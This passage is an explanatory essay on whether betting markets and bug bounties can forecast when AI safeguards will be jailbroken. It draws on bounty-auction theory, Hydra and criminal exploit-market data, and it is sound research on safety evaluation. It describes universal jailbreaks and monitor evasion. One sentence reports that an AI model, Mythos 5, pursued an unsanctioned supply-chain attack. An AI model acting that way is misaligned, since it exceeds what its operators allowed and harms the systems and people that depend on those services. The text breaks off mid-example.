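# Can betting and bounty markets forecast which attacks will defeat an AI safeguard?

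## What is being forecast, and the two kinds of market

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system from giving dangerous help or acting harmfully. Developers of large language models need safeguards because a model that can help a chemist or a network engineer can also help someone build a weapon or break into a power company. Safeguards sometimes fail, so some developers pay outsiders to find the failures before attackers do. Anyone can also open a bet on whether a given safeguard will fail. Both practices attach a sum of money to a possible failure, and that sum might serve as a forecast.

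### Safeguards and how they fail

Developers usually combine several safeguards. They train the model to refuse certain requests, and they also run classifiers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), on one of its Claude models, describes classifiers as smaller AI systems that monitor an interaction and block the model when a request or an answer looks harmful. Other safeguards search past conversations for patterns of misuse and control who may use the model. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests leading models, adds maintenance safeguards, which are meant to keep the others effective as new attacks appear.

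A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that only clearly safe ones get through. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer only these probably harmless requests, so it matters very little. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets one specific dangerous behaviour out of the model. Developers worry most about a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across most or all of a set of forbidden requests. Davies explains in *State of Jailbreaks* that a harmful project takes many exchanges with the model, so an attacker needs a method that keeps working.

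Reports differ on how many requests a jailbreak must unlock to count as universal. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) used eight target requests from various harmful categories and required a universal jailbreak to succeed on all eight. An answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the score of an answer from the same model without safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation FAR.AI, called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded more than 75 percent of the time in at least one of five domains, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. A jailbreak that worked on 80 percent of the biological requests and on nothing else would therefore be universal only under FAR.AI's definition.

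Monitor evasion is harmful behaviour, by a user or a model, that a system watching for it fails to flag. It overlaps with jailbreaking but is not the same. A jailbreak can succeed and still trigger an alarm that gets the user's account closed an hour later, and a classifier can miss something dangerous that nobody tried to disguise. The harm may also start with the model. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute published an examination of why Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, meaning an attack through software or services that other systems rely on. A forecast that covered only jailbreaks would leave out such cases.

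### Why anyone wants the forecast before release

The leading AI developers have published frameworks that tie safeguards to what a model can do. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, explains that a company sets a capability threshold, tests whether a model has reached it, and deploys additional safeguards if the model could otherwise enable serious harm. The case for releasing the model then rests on those safeguards. Tests before release show how well the safeguards withstand existing attacks, but the company also has to judge how well they will withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet.

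Fable 5 shows how much can depend on that judgement. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), company staff, outside firms and the American and British governments had by then spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. On June 12, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Fable 5 came back on July 1 with a new classifier. Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had signed an order for voluntary government vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest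 AI models offline to comply* (2026). A credible estimate of the chance of a serious break would be useful to both the government and the developer during that vetting.

The number would have to be for the right event, though. Anthropic had said at launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible, and it held that the Amazon technique was minor and exposed no capability that other public models lacked. A forecast that "somebody will get around some safeguard" would have been correct but would not have resolved the dispute between the company and the government.

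### Four questions

Forecasters can predict whether someone will break a safeguard, by when, at what cost, or with which broad class of attack.

The answer to the first question is uninformative without a date or a definition of a break. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reported the AI Security Institute's finding that every system it had tested could still be bypassed in some way. The question becomes informative once it specifies a serious kind of break and a deadline, but it then includes part of the second question.

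Models with the same answer to the first question can differ in how much they cost to jailbreak. Timm and colleagues estimated that random search through their collection of known techniques would find a universal jailbreak for about $58 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and about $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none on Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The class of attack also needs its own question. The study tested only fixed attacks and left out those that query the target repeatedly and adapt to its replies, so a defender can learn little about adaptive attacks from the Fable 5 result.

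Suppose a company releases a model named Heron on March 1, and a market opens on the statement "an independent judge will confirm a universal jailbreak of Heron by June 30". The market price implies a 30 percent chance. The statement could come true because a hobbyist breaks Heron in the first week for $50, or because a professional team breaks it in the last week of June after spending $200,000, using a class of attack the hobbyist has never heard of. The bet would pay the same in both cases, though the company would respond to them very differently. The 30 percent is only the chance that Heron will be broken, under one definition and by one deadline. It doesn't indicate when a break is most likely, what it would cost, or which layer of the safeguards needs work. A second contract with a deadline of March 31 would give some information about timing. If it implied 10 percent, the other 20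 points would be the chance that the first confirmed break comes in April, May or June. Forecasting the cost or the class of attack would require contracts that specify them.

### The two instruments

A bounty is a reward offered in advance for a verified report of a flaw. For example, OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems in its products in March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens.

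A bounty pays only those who demonstrate a break. A prediction market contract pays whoever holds the right side when the event is decided, including people who never tested the model. Someone with good reason to think that Heron's safeguards will hold can therefore make money from that belief in a prediction market, but not from a bounty.

Probability polls are similar to prediction markets, but no money changes hands on each forecast. Participants state a percentage and compete for points or prizes. In *Betting on Cyber*, Brooks and Rosenzweig (2021) preferred polls for cybersecurity, partly because participants can also explain their forecasts.

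### Why 30 cents means 30 percent

Suppose the Heron contract pays $1 if the break happens and nothing if it does not, and trades at 30 cents. A trader who puts the chance of a break at 40 percent values the contract at 40 cents and expects to gain 10 cents by buying it. A trader who puts the chance at 20 percent can buy the opposite contract, which costs 70 cents and pays $1 if Heron survives. This trader values that contract at 80 cents, so also expects to gain 10 cents. Purchases by the first kind of trader push the price up and purchases by the second push it down, as *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) describes using an election. The price settles where the two pressures balance. Only a trader who thinks the chance is exactly 30 percent expects no profit from either contract, which is why people treat the price as the market's probability. *Probability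 and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2012) follows the same convention, equating a price of 75 cents with a 75 percent chance.

The convention depends on some conditions. Traders must have enough money at stake, since an expert may not bother to correct a wrong price to earn $15. Some traders must also know something about the question. Brooks and Rosenzweig noticed that few people had answered the cybersecurity questions on public forecasting sites, and suspected that technical questions would draw the fewest answers. They also pointed out that a money market needs unskilled bettors, because skilled bettors profit from their losses.

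The traders must also agree on how the contract will settle. If someone had sold a contract in June 2026 on whether Fable 5 would "be jailbroken" that month, holders of both sides could have claimed the dollar, one citing the government's action and the other Anthropic's view that the finding was minor. The price of such a vague contract is partly a forecast of the judge's decision. A shared severity scale would help, because a contract could then specify a level on it. Anthropic has published a draft scale from 0 to 4, and the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system in November 2026 (Ferreira, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, 2026).

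Even when all this holds, economists disagree about whose probability the price represents. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) reviews the dispute. Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz showed in 2006 that if traders have logarithmic utility, a standard way to model caution about risk, the price equals the average of their beliefs weighted by their budgets. A trader with $800 who believes 20 percent and a trader with $200 who believes 70 percent would produce a price of 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 70 = 30 percent. Charles Manski showed in the same year that if traders care only about expected profit, the same price is compatible with a wide range of average beliefs. If they all have equal budgets and stake everything, the price settles at 30 cents when 30 percent of them believe the chance is above 30 percent and the rest believe it is below. Their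 average belief could then lie almost anywhere between 9 and 51 percent. Wolfers and Zitzewitz replied that the price stays informative under reasonable assumptions about risk. So a price of 30 cents is evidence that the chance is nearer 30 percent than 80, but only weak evidence that it is 30 percent rather than 40.

### Checking a forecast against events

A base rate is how often a given kind of event has happened before. If judges had confirmed universal jailbreaks in 12 of the last 20 comparable models within four months of release, the base rate would be 60 percent, and anyone trading Heron contracts at 30 cents should know why Heron is so much safer. The base rate depends heavily on which kind of event is counted. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking models, publishes a record of safety tests called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives Google's Gemini 4 Neon a 5.7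 percent chance of a break within one attempt on its chemical-weapons test. Fifty independent attempts at that rate would produce at least one break about 95 percent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a filter that stops one will tend to stop its near copies, but the rate per attempt can still be very different from the rate per model.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of 200 contracts that traded at 30 cents, about 60 should pay out. If 110 pay out, prices at that level were much too low. A single contract cannot show good or bad calibration. A forecaster who repeats the base rate for every model can be well calibrated while giving no help in telling a strong safeguard from a weak one.

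The log score measures the accuracy of each forecast and rewards that kind of discrimination. In the form used here, it equals 1 plus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0 whatever happens, and a perfect forecast scores 1. A forecast of 30 percent for a break scores −0.74 if the break happens and 0.49 if it does not. Confident errors are penalized far more heavily, so a forecaster who gave the break a 1 percent chance scores −5.64 if it happens. Forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. If the true chance is 30 percent, a forecaster who states 30 percent will average 0.12, while one who lowers the figure to 10 percent will average −0.10.

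### The size of a bounty

None of these checks applies directly to a bounty, because the payer sets its size and that size is not a probability. A company can raise its reward from $10,000 to $50,000 without any change in the strength of its safeguard. The figure becomes a price only when someone accepts or declines it. If a researcher hands over a working jailbreak for $20,000, the company learns that this researcher would sell for $20,000 or less. If another researcher has a working jailbreak and declines the offer, the jailbreak is worth more than $20,000 to that researcher, who may want to sell it elsewhere, use it or publish it.

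## What an unclaimed reward says about the cost of an attack

*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) worked out when a company can treat an unclaimed reward as a good sign. The paper was about ordinary commercial software, whose buyers could not tell a secure product from an insecure one. Producers therefore gained little by making their products secure, and Schechter wanted a number that buyers could compare.

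### Two bounds on the cost to break

Schechter defined the cost to break a system as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. This is the cost to the best-placed attacker, not a typical one. It is an expected cost, so it allows for luck. Someone who spends $500 on each attempt and succeeds once in 50 attempts has an expected cost of $25,000 per break. Cryptographers already reasoned this way, adding up what an adversary would pay for the cheapest suitable equipment and the best known techniques. A system that costs at least $1,000 to break can protect $100 from a thief who only wants money, unless the thief can spread the cost over ten or more thefts. That exception matters for AI safeguards, since a universal jailbreak is valuable because it can be reused.

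An upper bound on the cost of an attack is easy to get. Suppose a company offers $5,000 for a working exploit of a rival's product, and someone sells it one. A criminal could have bought the same exploit for the same price, so breaking the rival's product costs at most $5,000. It may cost far less, since the seller may have found the flaw in an afternoon. The bound holds only until the rival fixes that flaw. FAR.AI's $58 estimate for Grok 4.5 is a similar bound, although it comes from testing rather than a purchase.

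A lower bound is harder to establish. The company has to offer a fixed reward for every distinct flaw in its own product, repair each one, and continue until the reports stop. Anyone who believes they can find a flaw for less than the reward has a reason to look for it, and to report it rather than sell it to a criminal who offers less. Schechter argued that if the reports stop while the reward is $20,000, the company can claim that its product costs at least $20,000 to break.

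This argument depends on the company fixing every reported flaw. If it left one open, an attacker who heard about it could get in for almost nothing, even while the reward for new flaws went unclaimed. But when an AI developer retrains a classifier after each report, the safeguard changes slightly, so earlier months without a claim are weaker evidence about the version now in use.

Schechter's early example was the encryption company RSA, which offered up to $200,000 to anyone who could break the keys its system used. Schechter thought the prize might have helped the system become an industry standard, even though rival systems rested on more rigorous mathematical assumptions. A company could also show that its product was harder to break than a competitor's if an unclaimed reward set a lower bound of $20,000 on the cost of breaking its own product, and buying a flaw in the competitor's set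 an upper bound of $5,000. A trusted third party would confirm the purchase without passing the flaw to the competitor.

Offering $20,000 from the first day would be wasteful, because a new product may contain dozens of flaws that cost $50 each to find. Schechter therefore proposed a reward that starts low and rises. Suppose Ana can find a flaw for $300 and Ben can find it for $900. Ana would like to wait for a $5,000 reward, but once the reward passes $900, Ben has a reason to find the flaw and claim the money. The company is therefore likely to pay Ana between $300 and $900, and the latest price it paid is an estimate of the current cost to break the product.

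### The bug auction

Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, recognised this scheme as a reverse Dutch auction. In a Dutch auction, the price starts high and falls until a buyer accepts it. Here the software producer is the only buyer, and the price rises until a seller accepts it. After each verified report, the reward returns to its starting value R₀ and then rises at a rate r, so after a time t without another verified report it is R₀ + rt. A minor defect earns only a fraction of the reward but still resets it to R₀.

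A trusted third party runs the auction. It checks each report, ranks its severity and pays the tester, so the producer can't avoid payment by pretending someone else reported the flaw earlier. Testers can remain anonymous, but their reports must include a program that demonstrates the flaw, which makes checking quick.

Ozment illustrated the auction with an invented firm, SecureCompany, which starts the reward at $100. After ten hours a tester named Alice reports a minor defect worth a tenth of the reward and receives $11. Testers keep finding defects for two months, and then fourteen days pass without a report, bringing the reward to $436. Ozment's text gives the rate of increase as $1 a day, but the arithmetic uses $1 an hour (100 + 1 × 24 × 14 = 436). At $1 a day the reward would be only $114. Ozment corrects the rate to $1 an hour in *Vulnerability Discovery & Software Security* (2007),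 a doctoral dissertation that reworks the paper.

SecureCompany then releases the product, restarts the reward at $250 and pays for four more flaws. After 32 days without another reported flaw, it issues press releases about the unclaimed reward of $1,018, and sales jump. But the reward would have risen from $250 to $1,018 in those 32 days even if nobody had been testing the product. Ozment's dissertation argues that a rising reward corrects for this, because if too few people are looking, it will keep growing until it attracts more. That may eventually be true, but at $1,018, a professional who charges $100 an hour would need about a 10 percent chance of success to justify an hour's work.

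Ozment also conceded that the sum is small next to what a popular product protects. Strictly, an unclaimed $1,018 shows that the product can safely guard information worth $1,018 in total across all its customers. Ozment thought the figure was more useful for comparing products.

### Cheating and other problems

Testers could abuse the auction through resale and collusion. Schechter noted that a tester might sell a flaw cheaply to several buyers, but argued that any of them could then report it for the full reward if the producer accepted anonymous reports. Ozment agreed that the producer would eventually hear of the flaw, but pointed out that criminals might too. A tester could also report a flaw and then sell it, truthfully telling buyers that it had not yet been fixed. Ozment proposed withholding part of the reward if anyone exploited the flaw before the producer could fix it. This would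 deter only testers who could resell the flaw for less than the amount withheld.

An employee could collude with an outside partner by planting a subtle flaw for the partner to report. Testers could also agree to wait for a higher price. To discourage such agreements, Ozment recommended keeping the exact number of testers secret, so that colluding testers could never be sure they were the only ones looking.

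The producer can cheat in five ways. It can refuse to pay, leak an exploit so that it owes only the reduced reward, or end the auction early. It can also have an accomplice report a planted flaw, either to reset a reward that has grown too large or to escape a high opening reward that it advertised to attract testers. A third party that holds the money in advance prevents some of this, and Ozment relied on the producer's concern for its reputation to discourage the rest. The producer also seems able to deceive its customers, although Ozment judged that it has no workable way to do so and that the five tricks harm only testers. It can write narrow rules, answer reports slowly and wait until the unclaimed reward looks impressive.

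Even an honest auction has what Ozment called fundamental problems. A standing offer can become expensive, especially just after release, when customers use the product in conditions no tester tried. A run of repairs can make the product look insecure. The producer starts paying for reports it used to get for free, and the copies it gives testers can end up with people who only want free software.

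The 2004 paper lists a fifth problem, which Ozment's dissertation drops: a tester who has found a flaw may be able to wait safely for the reward to grow. This follows if flaws are scattered at random, because two people will then rarely find the same one. The security researcher Eric Rescorla had made that assumption when he argued that finding flaws may not reduce the total cost of security breaches. The dissertation looks at Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, which credited outside finders with 182 flaws. At least two people had independently reported 14 of these, or 7.7 percent, before Microsoft released a fix. The count is rough, since Microsoft may not have credited every repeat report and may have treated some similar flaws as one. Still, it suggests that a tester who waits takes a real but modest risk that someone else will report the flaw first.

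### Turning silence into a probability

Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model from the previous section, offers $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, and each competent searcher has an independent 2 percent chance of being able to break Heron for less than the reward. The probability that n searchers all fail is then 0.98ⁿ, so the reward stays unclaimed 82 percent of the time with 10 searchers and about 2 percent of the time with 200.

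Suppose the developer starts out thinking Heron is equally likely to be weak, with the 2 percent chance per searcher, or strong, with a 0.1 percent chance. The last column of the table uses Bayes' rule to show how far silence should change that view. The rule weighs each possibility by how likely silence would be if it were true.

| Searchers | Silence if Heron is weak | Silence if Heron is strong | Chance that Heron is strong, given silence |
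|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 99% | 55% |
| 50 | 36% | 95% | 72% |
| 200 | 2% | 82% | 98% |

An unclaimed reward is little evidence that Heron is strong unless the developer knows how much effort went into the search. The developer can be fairly confident in Heron after 200 searchers fail, but learns almost nothing after 10 fail. If it doesn't know how many people searched, and thinks 10 and 200 equally likely, an unclaimed reward raises both the chance that Heron is strong and the chance that only 10 people searched from 50 to 68 percent.

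Companies usually can't observe how much effort testers put in. Ozment suggested that testers register with the third party in return for a lower reporting fee, which would give at least a rough count of them. Customers need that count to interpret an unclaimed reward, but this conflicts with the advice to keep the number of testers secret. The third party could perhaps publish it after the auction ends. Ozment also considered paying people for proof that they had searched and found nothing, but someone who has done no testing can always offer such a report for less than someone who has, so a trusted body would have to do the testing itself or certify the testers.

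Another way to measure effort is to plant a flaw. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) proposes planted flaws mainly to attract more searchers with the chance of an extra prize, but adds that they can also indicate how many people are searching and how deeply. If one searcher in ten would find the planted flaw, 10 searchers would all miss it 35 percent of the time, and 200 would almost never all miss it. If nobody reports the flaw, the developer can therefore rule out a large, capable crowd. To prove afterwards that it planted the flaw on purpose, the developer can publish an encrypted description before the search begins. Few developers would want to weaken a safeguard that the public relies on, so this method is better suited to a separate test copy.

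The length of time a reward has gone unclaimed is a poor substitute for a count of the people looking for flaws. Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske cite an estimate that the chance of finding a flaw falls in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since the programme began, because researchers move on to newer programmes. At that rate, a programme's first year would bring only about 4.4 times as many finds as its first month.

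### When a search is worth the effort

A searcher who cares only about money will start if the chance of winning, multiplied by the reward, exceeds the cost of the effort. A 2 percent chance at $25,000 is worth $500, which pays for five hours of work at $100 an hour. If a serious attempt with the same chance of success takes 40 hours, the reward would have to exceed $200,000.

For a lone searcher, this condition is the same as Schechter's comparison of the reward with the expected cost per break. Competition changes the comparison, because a searcher can find a flaw and still lose the prize to someone else. In *Crowdsearch*, Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan (2023) modelled a contest with one hidden object and one prize, which goes to a randomly chosen searcher among those who find the object. Each searcher's chance of winning is the chance that anyone finds the object, divided by the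 expected number of searchers.

For Heron, with a 2 percent chance of success per attempt and a $25,000 reward, each of 10 searchers has a 1.8 percent chance of winning, worth $457 on average. Each of 200 searchers has a 0.49 percent chance, worth $123. If an attempt costs $400, the reward can support at most 24 searchers, and there is a 62 percent chance that all 24 would fail. To support 200, the developer would have to offer about $81,000. A $25,000 reward therefore won't attract enough searchers for its going unclaimed to be convincing evidence, at least if they do this calculation.

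Inviting more people doesn't necessarily raise the chance of success. In one example in *Crowdsearch*, each searcher has an even chance of finding the object, and the costs of searching range from a quarter of the prize to one and a quarter times the prize. The chance that somebody finds the object never exceeds about 80 percent, however many people the organiser invites, because only about three of them can expect to gain by searching. In another example, most people's costs are close to the value of the prize, and inviting four people instead of two lowers the chance of success from 31.1 to 29.2 percent. The chance approaches certainty in a large crowd only if some people can search at almost no cost, perhaps because they enjoy it.

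Google's bug bounty programme offers some evidence on how real searchers respond to money. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) examines the effects of Google raising its top reward from $31,337 to $101,010 in July 2024. Over the next six months, reports about the most sensitive systems rose by an average of three a month. Reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptional rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month. The number of first-time participants hardly changed. The extra reports came from veterans who turned to more valuable targets and from a small group of very productive newcomers.

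Wang and colleagues explain this by separating professionals, who search for income, from incidental researchers, who notice flaws while using Google's products for something else. Higher pay has little effect on the incidental researchers, who are most of the participants. The study can't rule out other causes, but we would expect its result if some serious flaws had gone unreported because the old rewards were too low to justify looking for them. Counting participants can also mislead, since a thousand incidental users may search less thoroughly than five professionals.

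### Where the assumptions fail

The calculations so far treat searchers as risk-neutral, meaning that they value a 2 percent chance at $25,000 as much as a certain $500. Ozment accepted this assumption because there was no evidence either way, but it is doubtful for an individual with a 98 percent chance of going unpaid. A searcher with $10,000 in savings and logarithmic utility, the standard model of caution that the previous section used for traders, would spend at most about $250 on the attempt, half the risk-neutral limit. A company that ignores this caution will overestimate how much searching its reward produces. Hobbyists can cause the opposite error, because they may search for longer than the money justifies.

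The lower bound also requires that nobody else pays more than the reward. Breidenbach, Daian and colleagues note in *Enter the Hydra* (2018) that some flaws may sell for ten to a hundred times the official bounty. If a tester spends $5,000 to find a flaw and sells it elsewhere for $200,000, the company's $25,000 reward stays unclaimed, and the company wrongly concludes that its product costs at least $25,000 to break. Ozment acknowledged that the producer will not hear of a flaw if it is worth more than the reward on the black market or if the finder would rather exploit it. The upper bound still holds, because a completed sale proves that somebody would sell an exploit at that price.

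Searchers who think alike do not make independent attempts. If Heron's 200 searchers belong to 10 groups, and everyone in a group tries the same methods, they may make only 10 independent attempts between them. The chance that nobody claims the reward is then 82 percent instead of 2 percent. People who learn from the same published jailbreaks could easily end up trying the same methods. Their failure would be good evidence that Heron resists those methods, but much weaker evidence that it resists other classes of attack.

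Searchers must also expect the company to pay promptly and in full. If they think there is only a 60 percent chance that the company will accept a valid report, a $25,000 reward is worth $15,000 to them, and an attempt that would have justified $500 of effort justifies only $300. The advertised maximum can also mislead. Wang and colleagues found that even exceptional reports to Google earned $13,017 on average after the increase, although the top reward was $101,010. Searchers plan around the likely payment, so an unclaimed offer of "up to $101,010" does not support a lower bound of $101,010 on the cost of an attack. Payment is even less certain for jailbreaks, because someone has to judge whether a model's answer was harmful enough to count, whereas a program can often demonstrate a software flaw conclusively.

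### Rewards when the money at risk is visible

A high unclaimed reward can be a sign of a strong product or of a company's doubts about its product, depending on how the company sets rewards. In Schechter's scheme, it is a sign of a strong product. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) derives a pricing rule under which the best reward for a severe flaw rises with the likelihood that severe flaws remain and falls as testing removes them, so a company that followed it would offer more when it trusted its product less. To interpret a $100,000 reward, an outsider therefore needs to know why the company chose that amount.

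Breidenbach and colleagues found that the choice can be less arbitrary for smart contracts, which are small programs that run on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) and often hold digital money. Anyone can look up a contract's balance, which is often the amount a thief could take. Their system, Hydra, runs several independently written versions of the same contract, called heads. The contract proceeds only if all the heads give the same output. If they disagree, at least one must be wrong, so the contract stops, automatically pays a bounty to whoever triggered the disagreement, and lets the owners recover their money.

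An honest searcher can earn the bounty by breaking one head, while a thief has to make every head fail in the same way. Breidenbach and colleagues call the ratio of the two probabilities the exploit gap. If an input is 1,000 times as likely to break at least one head as to break them all in the same way, the gap is 1,000.

Now suppose that a would-be thief has found a flaw in one head. Reporting it earns the bounty immediately. Keeping it quiet pays only if the thief finds a way to break all the heads before an honest searcher reports any flaw. If α is the speed at which honest searchers work divided by the speed of the thief, the thief wins that race with probability 1/(α × gap + 1). Reporting is therefore the better choice whenever

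bounty > balance / (α × gap + 1).

Breidenbach and colleagues estimated an average gap of 4,400 for three heads, using data from an older NASA experiment in which programmers wrote several versions of the same software. With that gap, a bounty of about $227 would protect a contract holding $1 million if the thief and the honest searchers are equally fast. If the thief works ten times as fast as all the honest searchers combined, the bounty has to be about $2,270. If the gap is only 75, the bounty has to be about $13,200 even when the two sides are equally fast.

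The result depends on the heads failing in different ways. Earlier experiments had shown that independently written programs often share mistakes, and a mistake shared by every head lets a thief take the whole balance. A thief who found such a mistake would not report it for a bounty smaller than the balance. The formula also assumes that a thief who keeps a flaw secret can lose the bounty to somebody else. On a blockchain, this required an extra mechanism to hide each claim until it is too late for anyone to submit another ahead of it. Breidenbach and colleagues put a three-headed contract on the public Ethereum blockchain with a $3,000 bounty.

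Hydra removes much of the doubt about payment, because the contract pays the first valid claim without anyone's approval. The money a contract holds is also a kind of standing reward for anyone who can steal it, so a contract that has openly held $1 million for a year has survived a stronger test than one with a $3,000 bounty and nothing inside. An observer would still have to know whether capable thieves had noticed the contract.

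An AI developer could borrow part of the design by paying for any method that gets past one of several safeguards, before an attacker learns to get past all of them. Calculating the right payment would be much harder than for a smart contract. The developer would need to know how often a method that defeats one safeguard also defeats the others, and how much damage a complete break could do. For a smart contract, the damage can be measured by the balance it holds. There is no public balance for a jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon, so the developer would have to estimate the harm.

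## Whether software exploit prices track real attacks

People have bought and sold software flaws for about two decades, so this market provides the longest record for testing whether prices help predict real attacks. Much of the trade is in exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a flaw.

### What the buyers pay for

*Navigating vulnerability markets and bug bounty programs* (Zrahia, 2024) divides the trade in software flaws into white, grey and black markets. In the white market, software companies buy flaws to fix them. The grey market is legal but anonymous, and its buyers want flaws for offensive uses. The black market is illegal.

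A software company pays for a report detailed enough to let it repair a flaw, and once the repair is out, it has no reason to pay for that flaw again. According to *What Is a Bug Worth?*, an unsigned analysis of the exploit trade, Apple raised its top reward in 2025 to $2 million for a full chain, a series of exploits that together take over a device.

Brokers and governments pay for zero-days, which are working exploits that the software company does not know about, and they want them to keep working. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense advertised offers of $7 million for an iPhone exploit chain, $5 million for an Android one and $9 million for one that arrives by text message and needs no action from the victim. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), from the same unsigned site, does not count a broker's price list as evidence of a sale. It gives more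 weight to reporting with named sources, such as the Washington Post's 2021 report that the firm Azimuth received $900,000 for getting into the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone. Some government customers buy access instead of exploits. According to a March 2025 US indictment, the Chinese contractor i-Soon charged $10,000 to $75,000 per compromised email account.

Criminals who want to infect many ordinary machines can often succeed with an old exploit, because many owners are slow to install security updates. As Zrahia notes, exploit code therefore keeps some of its black-market value after the flaw becomes public.

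Attackers may keep outbidding software companies however secure the product is. *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, a 2015 post by HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes, argues that routine six-figure rewards would tempt programmers and testers to quit their jobs and hunt for flaws, leaving nobody to fix them. If so, companies have a reason to limit bounties that attackers don't share, so a low bounty beside a high broker price is weak evidence about the product's security.

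### Seven years of a Russian cybercrime market

In *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, Allodi (2017) directly tested the link between exploit prices on a criminal market and real attacks. Allodi spent about six months building a credible false identity on Russian hacking forums before the administrators of one market granted access. The paper calls this market RuMarket to protect the researchers. As a member, Allodi could read all of the market's adverts and discussions from July 2010 to April 2017.

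Allodi searched the commercial section for CVE numbers, the standard public identifiers for software flaws, and went through 194 discussion threads with about 3,000 posts. After Allodi dropped sellers whom the market had banned or reported as cheats, 89 exploits remained, for 57 flaws in Microsoft and Adobe products and in Java. Twenty-two sellers offered them in 38 packages.

Searching by CVE number misses undisclosed flaws, but RuMarket seems to have had few of those. In a random sample of 50 posts about exploits, Allodi found adverts for 35 exploits, 30 of which had a CVE number. Only one was a zero-day, and there was no sign that anyone bought it. Buyers asked for CVE numbers to check a seller's claims before paying.

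| Package | Number | What the buyer gets | Median price | Price range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone | 26 | Usually one exploit, to adapt and deliver | $3,000 | $100–8,000 |
| Malware | 6 | Malicious software with an exploit built in | $1,250 | $420–4,000 |
| Exploit kit | 6 | About three weeks' rent of a server that attacks its visitors, typically with seven exploits | $400 | $150–2,000 |

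Among the standalone packages, a Microsoft exploit cost about $2,800 on average and an Adobe exploit about $880. Allodi found no evidence that the price depended on the flaw's official severity score. A Java exploit that was 1 percent older cost about 1.4 percent less, but that estimate is based on five exploits. Prices for Microsoft and Adobe exploits fell much less with age. In the adverts, half of the new standalone exploits appeared within 75 days of the flaw's disclosure, and across all packages the delay shrank by roughly 30 percent a year.

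Allodi used the security company Symantec's records of attacks at scale to find out which exploits criminals had used. The comparison covered only exploits that had been on sale for at least a year, to give Symantec time to notice them. Symantec had recorded attacks using the flaws behind 66 of these 78 exploits, or 85 percent. The share was 93 percent for flaws with a critical severity score and 62 percent for the rest.

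Allodi then estimated how the odds of an attack varied with the package's price, the number of replies to its advert and the severity of the flaw. With the other two factors held fixed, twice as many replies were associated with slightly more than twice the odds, and twice the price with about half the odds. For an exploit with the sample's average 85 percent chance of use, that chance would fall to about 73 percent if its package cost twice as much. The data are compatible with a doubling of the price lowering the odds by anywhere from about 9 to 73 percent.

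In RuMarket, higher prices went with fewer attacks. High prices may have deterred criminals, in which case price itself reduced attacks. Or sellers may have charged more for exploits that suited a few careful buyers. Symantec's data cover mass attacks on consumer machines, so an expensive exploit used quietly against ten companies could easily count as unused.

It is also unclear whether replies lead to attacks or follow them. Discussion may attract buyers who then attack, but buyers may also return to discuss an exploit that has already worked for them. Allodi counted replies over an advert's whole life and did not use the date of the first attack, so the study can't show that a trader watching the forum would have known about attacks in advance. Allodi says the results are correlations and do not establish cause.

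The sample is also small for this kind of analysis. Only 12 of the 78 exploits had no recorded attack, and some of the 78 are repackaged exploits for the same flaw. Almost everything on RuMarket exploited a flaw that was already public, so its prices are relevant to which known flaws criminals will use widely, but not to whether somebody will find a new flaw in a product. An AI developer's question about a safeguard is closer to the latter.

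### Three readings of a high price

An exploit can be expensive because its target is hard to break or because its target is valuable. An exploit for a phone that a billion people carry is worth more than an equally difficult one for an obscure printer. When there are few buyers, a high price can also reflect what one or two of them happen to need. One customer, for example, paid Azimuth $900,000 to get into one particular phone.

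Stronger defences and richer buyers probably both contributed to the rise in broker prices for phone exploits, but the prices alone don't show how much each contributed. The broker Zerodium once led the market with a top payout of about $2.5 million, but by the mid-2020s that no longer looked attractive, according to the news site ForkLog. Rivals with more money, notably Crowdfense, had entered the market. Apple and Google were also updating their software faster, which shortened an exploit's useful life.

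Even a price that exactly matched the cost of breaking the software would not show how likely a break is. Suppose a broker pays $500,000 for each distinct exploit of either of two messaging apps, Kestrel and Wren. Only one specialist team can attack Kestrel, and it makes one attempt a year, which costs $250,000 and succeeds half the time. Each year, 300 amateurs try to break Wren, at $5,000 an attempt and with a 1 percent chance of success.

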